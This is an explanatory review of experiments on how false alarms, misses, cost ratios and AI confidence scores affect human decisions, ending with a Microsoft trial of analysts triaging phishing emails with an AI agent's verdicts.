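When misses do much more harm than false alarms, it makes sense to set a low alarm threshold, even though most alarms may then be false. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is a 9.1% probability of a threat, and ten in eleven alarms right at that threshold are false. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this policy the fail-safe approach and blame it for the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related work. Intrusion detection is an extreme case because attacks make up so little of network traffic. Axelsson argued in 2000 that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of such systems.

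Lowering the cut-off helps only if people respond to the alarms. Cazares writes in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* that operators of air cargo screeners and bomb detectors may lose faith in a system that often raises false alarms, and ignore it or even turn it off. Suppose a lower cut-off raises the share of attacks that trigger an alarm from 80% to 95%. If people then ignore more than about 16% of the alarms at random, they will catch fewer attacks than they would by responding to every alarm at the old cut-off.

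Some experiments have found much lower response rates. According to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Roden and Layman, 2023), people told that an alarm is right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time respond to about that share of its alarms. If 25 of 100 alarms are real, someone who responds to 25 at random will miss about 19 threats and pursue about 19 false alarms. If a miss counts as 10 and a false alarm as 1, the total loss is about 206, compared with 75 for responding to every alarm.

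### Effects on compliance and reliance

In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance (acting on an alarm), and misses should reduce only reliance (not acting when there is no alarm). *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, found that false alarms reduced both.

Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which it did in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm detected all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but detected only 8 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

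| | Perfect alarm | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures reported after a true alarm | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms accepted as real | none occurred | 35% | none occurred |
| Failures reported although the alarm missed them | none occurred | none occurred | 95% |
| Response time after a true alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone system took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect one. They were even slower than students with no alarm, who took 0.91 seconds. Before any alarm sounded, their average error on the joystick task was 243, compared with 131 or less for students with a perfect alarm or none. This suggests they kept looking at the gauge, even though their alarm never missed a failure. Students with the miss-prone system also had a higher average error (182), but they responded to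 alarms immediately.

The agreement rates imply that the group with many false alarms missed about 3 of the 40 failures and made about 12 false reports. The group with many misses missed about 2 failures and made about 7 false reports. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false report, the losses would be about 40 and 23. But the second group did well only because it could watch the gauge. Someone who relied only on the alarms would have lost 32 with the first system and 320 with the second. Analysts who never look at cases without an alarm are in a similar position, so these results don't support a high cut-off for them.

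False alarms make people watch a gauge that they could safely ignore, perhaps because frequent alarms are distracting, as Dixon and colleagues suggest. People may also notice false alarms more than misses and come to distrust the whole system. Or they may watch the gauge to prepare for the next alarm, though this should have made them faster.

Wiczorek and Meyer cite two later experiments that found the same asymmetry. In Rice and McCarley (2011), people screened simulated X-rays of baggage with an aid that gave every verdict as a text message. They also received feedback after each image, so the aid's misses were as visible as its false alarms. False alarms still harmed performance and reduced use of the aid more than misses did, so noise and visibility can't be the whole explanation. The difference shrank in a second experiment, where neutral messages replaced the explicit false alarms.

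Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) gave 60 students a digit search like the one in the cancer-framing experiment, with the same red "target" and green "no target" messages. In two of the four groups, green messages were right 90% of the time, while red ones were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Students relied on the green messages when the red ones were 95% accurate. When the red ones were 75% accurate, the green ones had no significant effect on how readily students reported a target, even though they were equally accurate in both groups. In the other two groups, raising the accuracy of green messages from 75% to 95% did not significantly change compliance with red ones. With 15 students in each group, a modest effect could have gone undetected.

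Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, take this result to mean that the share of true alarms strongly affects reliance only below 75%. But the experiment tested only 75% and 95%, so it can't show where the effect begins.

Students lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm. If a miss had been ten times as bad, relying less on the machine could have helped them. A green message that is right 90% of the time leaves a 10% chance of a target, just above the 9.1% threshold. In that situation, people who distrust an all-clear and look for themselves may catch threats that the machine missed.

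Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias*, varied the points in a baggage task to encourage people to report threats readily, to report them cautiously, or to do neither. Under every set of payoffs, people reported threats faster with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one. Otherwise, response times and accuracy gave no evidence that one kind of machine error was generally more harmful. Whether one kind does more harm therefore seems to depend on the task.

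*Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust* (Chen, Mishler and Hu, 2021) compared phishing detectors that were right 60% or 90% of the time. Each detector made only false alarms or only misses, and people learned its reliability from a stated percentage or from feedback. Both the type of error and the way people learned about reliability affected trust and performance. A single percentage leaves out the type of error, which matters because a "legitimate" verdict is always right if all the errors are false alarms, while a "phishing" verdict is always right if they are all misses. SoS-VO's *Phishing for Billions*, a summary of two studies of security tools, reports that people became sceptical of programs that repeatedly flagged harmless messages, but that regular alerts from a very accurate program increased trust.

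### Login alerts with 50% or 86% false alarms

Roden and Layman tested how false alarms affect alert triage. Their 52 volunteers, recruited through a university in North Carolina, played junior analysts who had to escalate or dismiss "impossible travel" alerts. These alerts appear when someone logs in to the same account from two distant cities within a short time, such as Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart. The cause may be a stolen password or something harmless, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which can hide a user's location. Participants could consult a guide with typical travel times and a concern level for each city.

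Each participant judged 50 alerts, plus two included as attention checks. Of the 50, 25 were false alarms for the first group and 43 for the second, and the rest were attacks. Participants did not know how reliable the alerts were and got no feedback during the main task. They received course credit or a raffle entry regardless of performance. The analysis covers 51 people, 25 in the first group and 26 in the second.

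| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks escalated (hit rate), median | 83% | 86% |
| Attacks escalated (hit rate), mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were attacks (precision), median | 80% | 33% |
| Escalations that were attacks (precision), mean | 80% | 42% |
| Total time, median | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |

The second group took 40% longer and had much lower precision. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in hit rates was not (p = .098). Roden and Layman conclude that the results do not support the idea that more false alarms make analysts detect fewer attacks.

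This is weak evidence that false alarms are safe. There were only seven attacks, so each one changes a participant's hit rate by 14 percentage points, and a median of 86% means the typical participant caught six. The mean hit rate was nine points lower in the second group, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the means and standard deviations, runs from about 3 points better to 21 points worse. If the true difference were nine points, analysts would miss nine more of every 100 attacks. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, that is as bad as 90 extra false alarms. Everyone in a group also judged the same alerts, so adding participants would not correct the comparison if the second group's seven attacks were unusually easy or hard to recognise.

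The different mix of alerts, however, can explain most or all of the drop in precision. The first group's average results imply that it escalated about 20% to 28% of false alarms. If people with the same hit rate and the same tendency to escalate false alarms had judged the second group's alerts, their precision would have been about 31% to 39%, which is close to the second group's actual precision. Still, one participant in the second group described escalating extra alerts "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

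### When real attacks are rare

Roden and Layman suggest that people may start to miss more attacks only when attacks are much rarer, as in a phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018). Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails contained an attack. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock use the term "prevalence paradox" to mean that as automatic defences stop more attacks, people become worse at detecting the ones that remain.

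The sample was small, with 33 students according to the security company Kaspersky. At the 1% rate, each student saw only three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, the result at that rate depends on about 33 attack emails.

In *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the finding with real emails and attack rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The groups did not differ significantly in miss rate, sensitivity or criterion. In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) ran three experiments and found that rare phishing and a heavy email load could both affect how people classified messages. But people could barely tell phishing from legitimate email in any of the three experiments.

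When threats are rarer, even the best decision rule misses a larger share of them, including when misses are much worse than false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and the share of messages that are attacks falls from 20% to 1%, the best threshold for flagging a message rises from a likelihood ratio of 0.4 to 9.9. A higher miss rate is a sign of poor judgment only if people demand more evidence than this before flagging a message or get worse at telling attacks from harmless messages.

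Analysts who rarely see an attack may become worse at recognising one. Dutt, Ahn and colleagues, in *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance* (2012), trained 38 people on ten sets of 25 network events. Each set contained 3 threats for one group and 13 for the other. Participants had to discover that an event was a threat if an outside user had started it and it had triggered an alert. After each set they saw how many hits and errors they had made, but not which events they had got wrong.

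Both groups then judged a final set with 8 threats. People who had trained on frequent threats detected 81% of them, compared with 37% for the other group. The groups' false alarm rates were 8% and 4% respectively, and the difference was not significant. These results don't support Roden and Layman's statement that the group trained on frequent threats also had fewer false alarms. Misses and false alarms carried the same penalty. If a miss had counted as 10 and a false alarm as 1, the average loss over the final set would have been about 17 for the group trained on frequent threats and 51 for the other.

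The group averages give a d′ of about 2.3 for people trained on frequent threats and 1.4 for those trained on rare ones, so the second group was worse at telling threats from non-threats, not just more reluctant to report them. People in the second group often said they looked for the word "malicious", which was an unreliable sign, and their five most common rules did not include alerts. They had seen only 30 threats in training, compared with 130 for the other group. A queue full of false alarms could therefore cause misses even if analysts still trust the alarms, because analysts see too few attacks to learn what one looks like. Adding known attacks to their training might help, but the final set came straight after training, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit would last.

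### Checking instead of ignoring

In jobs where people can check alarms, the tendency to ignore them after frequent false ones may be overstated. Wiczorek and Meyer cite experiments by Bliss, Jeans and Prioux (1996) and by Manzey and colleagues in which people checked most alarms from unreliable systems instead of ignoring them. Drnec and colleagues report that people who get more false alarms spend more time and attention verifying alarms before they respond. Perceived risk can increase checking, as it did when Wiczorek and Meyer described their task as cancer screening. Roden and Layman's participants also spent longer on each alert when more alerts were false, an average of 21.4 seconds compared with 15.6.

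But checking alerts takes time that analysts may not have. Participants in the group with 50% false alarms judged two alerts for every attack, which took about 31 seconds. Those in the group with 86% judged about seven, which took 153 seconds. Most of this fivefold increase came from the larger number of alerts per attack, and a small part came from slower decisions. Real investigations can take much longer per alert. If a team lowers its cut-off without adding staff, it may miss attacks because nobody has time to open the alerts, even if its analysts would take every one seriously. A graded alarm could at least help them choose which to open first.

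## What do AI confidence scores do to decisions?

Analysts who don't have time to check every AI verdict must choose which ones to accept, and confidence scores should help them choose. In experiments, people follow an AI more readily when its score is high. This improves their decisions if the scores are accurate, but people rarely notice when they aren't, and they have trouble combining even accurate scores with their own knowledge. The experiments in this section all measured how often people were right or how close their answers were, and none weighted misses more heavily than false alarms.

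### High scores persuade, right or wrong

In an influential early experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people guessed whether someone's income was above a set amount, and errors in either direction counted the same. According to Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, participants were more likely to trust the AI when its confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. The scores did not make their final decisions more accurate.

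At a cost ratio of 10:1, trusting every "harmless" verdict above 80% would also be risky, since closing a case takes more than 90.9%.

Fregosi and colleagues tested the effect of misleading confidence labels. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles with five options each, first alone and then with advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, which was right on ten of the puzzles. Every wrong answer counted the same, and the task had no misses or false alarms. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the label was "calibrated" and by 2 points where it was "miscalibrated".

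But this experiment used an unusually strict definition of "calibrated". A calibrated label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and a miscalibrated label showed the reverse. Under the usual definition, a calibrated AI is still wrong on one in five of the answers it scores at 80%. The 18-point gap therefore compares perfectly helpful labels with perfectly misleading ones, and calibrating a real model would probably achieve less. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may have contributed to the gap.

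The experiment shows how strongly people respond to the confidence label. An index of how readily they rejected correct advice was 0.53 when the label was high and 5.96 when it was low. A similar index for accepting wrong advice was 0.46 with a high label and 0.14 with a low one. Participants also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 out of 4), but rated calibrated advice only slightly above miscalibrated advice (2.21 against 2.09).

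Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, compared showing people an AI's prediction alone with showing them the same prediction plus a chart of its uncertainty. The 445 online participants judged people's incomes, credit risk or school results. They were paid a flat $5, with no extra penalty for either kind of error. Those who saw the uncertainty made more accurate decisions, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. A second experiment found similar benefits from several ways of drawing the uncertainty. However, the researchers knew the right answers and used them to check the quality of the uncertainty estimates before showing them. They write that their method would be "reckless and naive" without those answers, which an analyst's tool does not have for live alerts.

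### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how much harm a moderate error in the confidence scores does and whether telling people about it helps. They asked 252 people which of three American cities a photo showed. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. All wrong answers counted equally.

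In a second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants then practiced on ten photos and learned which answers were right. The results below come from 30 later photos without feedback.

| AI's average confidence | Help | Noticed that the confidence was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy (points) |
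|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | no | 29% | 17% | 30% | 6.5 |
| 70% | no | does not apply | 27% | 28% | 11.9 |
| 80% | no | 26% | 27% | 41% | 7.2 |
| 60% | yes | 76% | 20% | 32% | 7.0 |
| 70% | yes | does not apply | 27% | 29% | 12.5 |
| 80% | yes | 74% | 20% | 32% | 8.0 |

(The share who switched when the AI was right looks low because many participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.)

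Without help, scores ten points too high cut the benefit of the AI by about 39%, and scores ten points too low cut it by about 45%. Most participants thought the scores were about right. With help, most recognised the problem, but their decisions did not significantly improve. People working with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Instead of subtracting ten points from each score, they came to distrust the AI's predictions too, although these were as accurate as before.

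A ten-point difference in the AI's accuracy can reverse a decision. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, closing a case is justified when the AI's "harmless" verdict is right 95% of the time, but not when it is right 85% of the time. If the interface shows 95% in both situations, warning analysts that the AI is overconfident may not be enough, because they also need to know how overconfident it is.

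### Does the AI's confidence rub off?

People use their own confidence to decide when to overrule a machine. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a small study of 27 students, found that each extra point in a student's confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This is a useful safeguard only if people's confidence reflects their ability.

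Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own answers partly reflects the AI's confidence. Their 270 participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, in three rounds of 40 cases. They worked alone in the first and third rounds and with an AI in the second. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, and its average confidence was 80.4%. Participants gave an answer and their confidence in it on every case, and in the second round they did this before seeing the AI's. They earned a $2 bonus for each round in which they got more than 90% right, so overestimating and underestimating income reduced their chance of a bonus equally.

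Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's during the second round. The AI was gone in the third round, but their confidence was still closer to the AI's than it had been in the first. The shift was smaller among people who learned after each case whether they had been right, and in their third round it was no longer significant. The AI's role made no significant difference, whether it advised participants, worked as their equal or made the decision itself.

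People's accuracy did not change between rounds. It averaged 64% without the AI, so confidence near 80% would have been about 16 points too high. The experiment had no group that did all 120 cases without an AI, so part of the shift in confidence could come from practice. Still, analysts who seldom learn what became of the alerts they closed are like the participants who got no feedback, whose confidence stayed closer to the AI's.

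### Probabilities or explanations?

An interface can also give reasons for an answer. In their main puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues asked 100 students to solve ten visual puzzles, with 20 students in each group. The AI's answer was right on six of them. Students earned 10 shekels for each correct answer, so every error cost the same.

Students without the AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups that saw its answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and no extra information made a significant difference. The four groups differed more on the four puzzles that the AI got wrong. Students who read a written explanation still found the right answer in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for students who saw the AI's probability for each option. The difference across the four groups just missed statistical significance (p = .055).

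Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles. The two models may have failed on different puzzles, and some failures may have been easier to spot than others.

The order reversed in a third experiment, where 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test for the same pay. ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions, explanations and probabilities, and again six of its ten answers were right. Students with its explanations recovered from 47.5% of its errors and got 72.5% of all questions right. Those with its probabilities recovered from 35.0% and got 47.0% right, which is worse than the AI's own 60%. One likely reason is that the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the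 numbers gave little warning. (The paper prints identical test statistics for recovery and for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake, but the gap in accuracy is large.)

An explanation that lets analysts check the reasoning may therefore protect them better than an unreliable score. But neither experiment had a "harmless" verdict that people could wrongly accept. Participants also had to find the right answer among several to recover from an error, while an analyst who doubts a "harmless" verdict only has to escalate.

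### Why accurate scores may not be enough

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) builds on the same researchers' earlier argument that a sensible person may be unable to make the best decisions even with perfectly calibrated confidence scores. The problem arises when, among cases with similar scores, the person is more confident of an outcome in the cases where it is less likely.

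Take 200 alerts that all have a score of 10%. Twenty are real attacks, so the score is calibrated. The analyst finds 100 of the alerts suspicious and 100 unremarkable. But only 5 of the suspicious ones are attacks, against 15 of the unremarkable ones, perhaps because the analyst distrusts logins from abroad, which mostly come from travelling staff, while attackers take care to look local. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the possible policies have these losses:

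| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Loss at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate only the suspicious alerts | 15 | 95 | 245 |
| Close all | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Escalate all | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Escalate only the unremarkable alerts | 5 | 85 | 135 |

The last policy is the best, but no sensible analyst would choose it, because it means escalating the alerts that look safer. Following both the score and one's own suspicion gives the worst result.

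Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure this problem with the maximum alignment error. Write a for the AI's confidence that a case is a threat and h for the person's. Compare any two groups of cases in which the second has at least as high an a and at least as high an h as the first. The second group should contain at least as large a share of threats. The alignment error is the largest amount by which the first group's share exceeds the second's:

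max [P(threat | a, h) − P(threat | a′, h′)], where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′.

In the example, this error is 15% − 5%, or 10 percentage points. The two researchers proved that the gap between the best possible decisions and the best a sensible person can make is proportional to the error. They propose calibrating the score separately for different levels of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The interface would then show 15% for the unremarkable alerts and 5% for the suspicious ones.

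The researchers tested the idea with 703 people and a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. A correct guess won a point and a wrong one lost a point, whichever colour the card was, and each point was worth £0.12. The AI was calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers controlled which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, the visible cards made red look less common when the pile held more red than the AI's score implied, and more common when it held less.

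When people's first guess was not the best one, they switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned group. A fourth group saw the same misleading cards with adjusted scores. The adjustment cut the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but people made the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The best achievable results were nearly the same across groups, so the 15-point gap probably came more from how people used the scores than from differences in what they could have achieved.

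To adjust scores this way, a security team would have to record how suspicious each analyst found an alert before showing them the score, then find out which alerts were real, including the closed ones. Few teams are likely to have such records.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

If people combine scores badly with their own judgement, it might be better to show them less. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays under four conditions. They saw the image alone, or with the AI's probability for each possible disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' assessments with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

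The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not make them more accurate on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards it. Their assessments improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The probabilities also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made the assessments of confident radiologists worse. The clinical history, which the AI had not used, did improve the radiologists' assessments.

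Agarwal and colleagues trace this pattern to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's figures too little weight, and they treated those figures as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. In the researchers' model, only the second mistake, which counts the same evidence twice, could by itself make people perform worse with the AI than without it.

A made-up case shows how this can lead to a miss. Suppose 30% of similar patients have the disease, and the image lacks a sign whose absence makes the disease three times less likely. The odds fall from 3:7 to 1:7, a probability of 12.5%. The AI's figure is low because it already reflects the missing sign. A radiologist who treats that figure as new evidence may divide the odds by three again, getting 1:21, or 4.5%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, follow-up is justified at 12.5% but not at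 4.5%, so the radiologist would wrongly dismiss the case.

The researchers' model assigns separate costs to misses and false alarms, but their main results report the quality of the estimates and the share of correct decisions, and both measures treat the two errors alike. After weighing accuracy against the cost of radiologists' time, they conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's figures. If radiologists used those figures better, many more cases would suit a radiologist and the AI working together.

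### When should an interface disclose the AI's score?

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a related team (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised 2026) worked out a general way to decide what to show. Online participants classified statements as true or false with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The team first measured V(x), how often participants were right when they saw a score of x, the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true.

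The best policy depends on two comparisons. The first is between V(x) and the accuracy of following the AI alone, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. When the AI was confident, people who saw its score were less accurate than the AI alone, so the best policy was to automate those cases and leave the uncertain ones to people.

The second comparison is between showing exact scores and merging them. Suppose the AI gives one statement 50% and another 90%, and the interface shows the average, 70%, for both. People do better with the exact scores if the average of V(50%) and V(90%) is higher than V(70%). This holds for any pair of scores if V is convex (its curve bends upwards), and the measured curve was convex. People put in less effort when the scores showed that the AI was confident, but the drop was too small for hiding the scores to have helped.

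A second experiment tested five policies, and the predicted accuracy of each was within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy. When people made every decision, showing the AI's confidence scores was clearly better than hiding them, and a signal with only three levels worked about as well as the exact score. When the AI decided the high-confidence cases by itself, showing people its scores on the rest added almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, people would still receive some cases, but the combination would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

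Participants gave the AI too little weight mainly because they overrated their own judgement, whereas the radiology study attributed this to insufficient confidence in the AI. If fact-checkers and radiologists differ in this way, a display that works for one group may not work for the other.

All these results concern plain accuracy, which counts calling a false statement true the same as calling a true one false. The method can handle other goals, and unequal costs would change which cases should go to a person. If a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, dismissing an alert with threat probability x has an expected loss of 10x, and escalating it has an expected loss of 1 − x. If the system automatically picks the option with the smaller loss, that loss peaks at about 0.91 when x is 9.1% and is only 0.5 when x is 50%. Whether an alert is a threat is most uncertain at 50%, but escalating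 it is an easy decision. Human judgement has the most room to help with alerts near 9.1%.

### Replacing the score with one cut-off

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) found a case where showing less did help. In the study, 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience approved or refused real past applications. An AI estimated the probability that each applicant would repay on time. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions and earned $0.10 for every correct one, so approving someone who defaulted cost the same as refusing someone who would have repaid.

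| What specialists saw with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.8% |
| The AI's exact score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

Specialists did significantly better with the 50% cut-off than in any other condition, and took about 7% less time than with the exact score. The cut-off's advantage over the exact score shrinks from 4.0 to 2.9 points after adjusting for differences between applications, but remains significant. When specialists were offered a choice at the end, however, 69 chose the exact score, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no AI.

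A less precise confidence score can help people who give the AI too little weight. If the AI puts an applicant at 60% and the specialist's own impression is 35%, a specialist who sees the 60% may still refuse. A specialist who sees only "above 50%" may approve, because that message also covers applicants at 95% and so sounds like a stronger endorsement. Hiding the exact score does little harm for applicants at 95%, because most specialists would approve them either way.

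The cut-off is 50% because both kinds of correct decision earned the same. At a 50% chance of repayment, someone who knew only the AI's score would expect to earn as much from approving as from refusing.

The specialist also has an impression of the applicant, which could move the best cut-off away from the AI's own break-even point. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that moving the cut-off changes the recommendation for applicants whose scores lie between the old and new positions, and also changes which specialists follow the message. If a small move hardly affects who follows the message, and those who do have fairly typical impressions of the applicants, the second effect is minor and the best cut-off is close to the AI's break-even point. In this trial, the specialists' impressions added nothing to the AI's score, which made the argument simpler. It also means that someone who always obeyed the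 50% message would have been right 82% of the time.

### How the cut-off moves with the cost ratio

When one kind of error is worse than the other, the break-even point becomes the escalation threshold. If approving a defaulter is ten times as bad as refusing a reliable applicant, the message should change at a repayment probability of 90.9%, or a 9.1% risk of default. If it is 100 times as bad, the message should change at a repayment probability of about 99%. The login alert has a score of 30%, so a message based on a 50% cut-off would read "below", which suggests closing the alert. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the message should read "above 9.1%".

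Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test a low cut-off that suited the costs. Their 30% and 70% cut-offs did worse under payoffs for which 50% was right, so their results are little evidence of how people would respond to one. When the cut-off was lower, specialists approved fewer of the applicants with a "yes" message, as they should if the message means less. Analysts would probably also find "above 9.1%" a weak reason to escalate, as people do with alarms that go off easily. Which analysts follow the message might then depend heavily on the cut-off, and the break-even point would no longer be a safe guide to where to set it.

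A single cut-off also hides which alerts are most urgent and discards detail that a well-informed person could use. The fact-checkers had information that the AI lacked, and the exact score served them at least as well as a coarser one. Analysts who can check logs or account history that the model did not use are more like those fact-checkers than like the loan specialists, so the case for hiding the exact score from them is weaker.

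## Do professional analysts miss more when an AI calls a case harmless?

Few of the confidence-score experiments tested people doing their own jobs, but some security analysts now see an AI's verdict before they open a case. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations, who described concern shifting from false alarms to attacks missed because analysts rely too much on language models. A randomised trial by Microsoft gives some support to that concern. Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict.

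### The Microsoft phishing trial

Large organisations ask staff to report suspicious emails, and most of the reported emails turn out to be harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts these reports. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it on 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each analyst judged 25 real emails as malicious or not malicious, and five of the 25 were attacks. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three arms:

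- The control arm (52 analysts) worked through the emails in random order without any AI.
- The "aware" arm (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read its reasons. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The "blind" arm (59) got the emails in the same order as the aware arm, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI had sorted them.

Bono told participants in the aware arm that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. These percentages are predictive values. In the drone experiment, being given predictive values led students to check fewer of the cases that had no alarm.

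The agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so Bono planted some. To create a miss, he took an attack the agent had caught, changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached reasons that would suit a similar harmless email. Every analyst's queue contained one planted miss and one planted false alarm.

| Email | Analysts' error | Aware arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that the AI called malicious | missed it | 12% | 18% |
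| Attack that the AI called not malicious (planted) | missed it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email that the AI called not malicious | called it malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless email that the AI called malicious (planted) | called it malicious | 54% | 48% |

Only the two middle differences are statistically significant. A "not malicious" verdict made analysts miss more attacks, but it also saved them from many false alarms. "Malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. Analysts in the aware arm also spent longer on each attack (2.8 minutes, compared with 1.9 in the control arm), which Bono takes as a sign that they did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes.)

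Each analyst saw only one planted miss, so the main result is that about 26 of 56 analysts in the aware arm missed the attack, against 9 of 52 in the control arm. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the AI's verdict may not explain all of it. In the aware arm, the planted miss always came after the first five emails, among 19 harmless ones, while the control arm met attacks throughout the queue. Some analysts in the aware arm may have relaxed once the attacks seemed to be over. The blind arm saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, so its miss rate on the planted emails would separate the two explanations, but Bono reports that rate only for the other two arms.

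The planted misses were also attacks the agent could recognise. The attacks it actually misses are probably more deceptive, and analysts working alone might miss more than 17% of those.

### Did the analysts trust the AI too much?

Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly passing a harmless email. This made a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for escalating an email was a 20% chance of attack.

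When the AI judged an email "not malicious", there was still a 5% chance that it was an attack. An analyst relying only on that verdict would earn an average of 0.95 points by accepting it and 0.20 by rejecting it. Accepting it therefore fitted the incentives, and would have done so as long as a miss cost no more than 19 times as much as a false alarm. Above that ratio, an analyst with no other information should treat every email the AI clears as an attack.

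But the analysts could also inspect the email. In the control arm, analysts called 83% of the planted-miss attacks malicious, but also 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared. An attack was therefore only about 2.4 times as likely as a harmless email to be called malicious. When an analyst judged an email malicious after the agent had called it harmless, the chance of an attack rose from 5% to 11%, which is still below 20%. Unless the email looked unusually suspicious, an analyst who disagreed with the agent would still have earned more points on average by accepting its verdict.

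If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 9.1%, and the same analyst should escalate the email. So the trial rewarded a degree of deference that would be a mistake where misses cost more. Pay also depended on speed. Each analyst's rank for speed was multiplied by their rank for points, and pay ranged from $85 for the top tenth down to $35 for most of the rest, so spending longer on 20 emails that were probably harmless could lower an analyst's pay. Because the trial used only one set of payoffs, it can't show whether analysts would have checked more carefully if a miss had cost them more.

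### Should the AI close harmless emails unseen?

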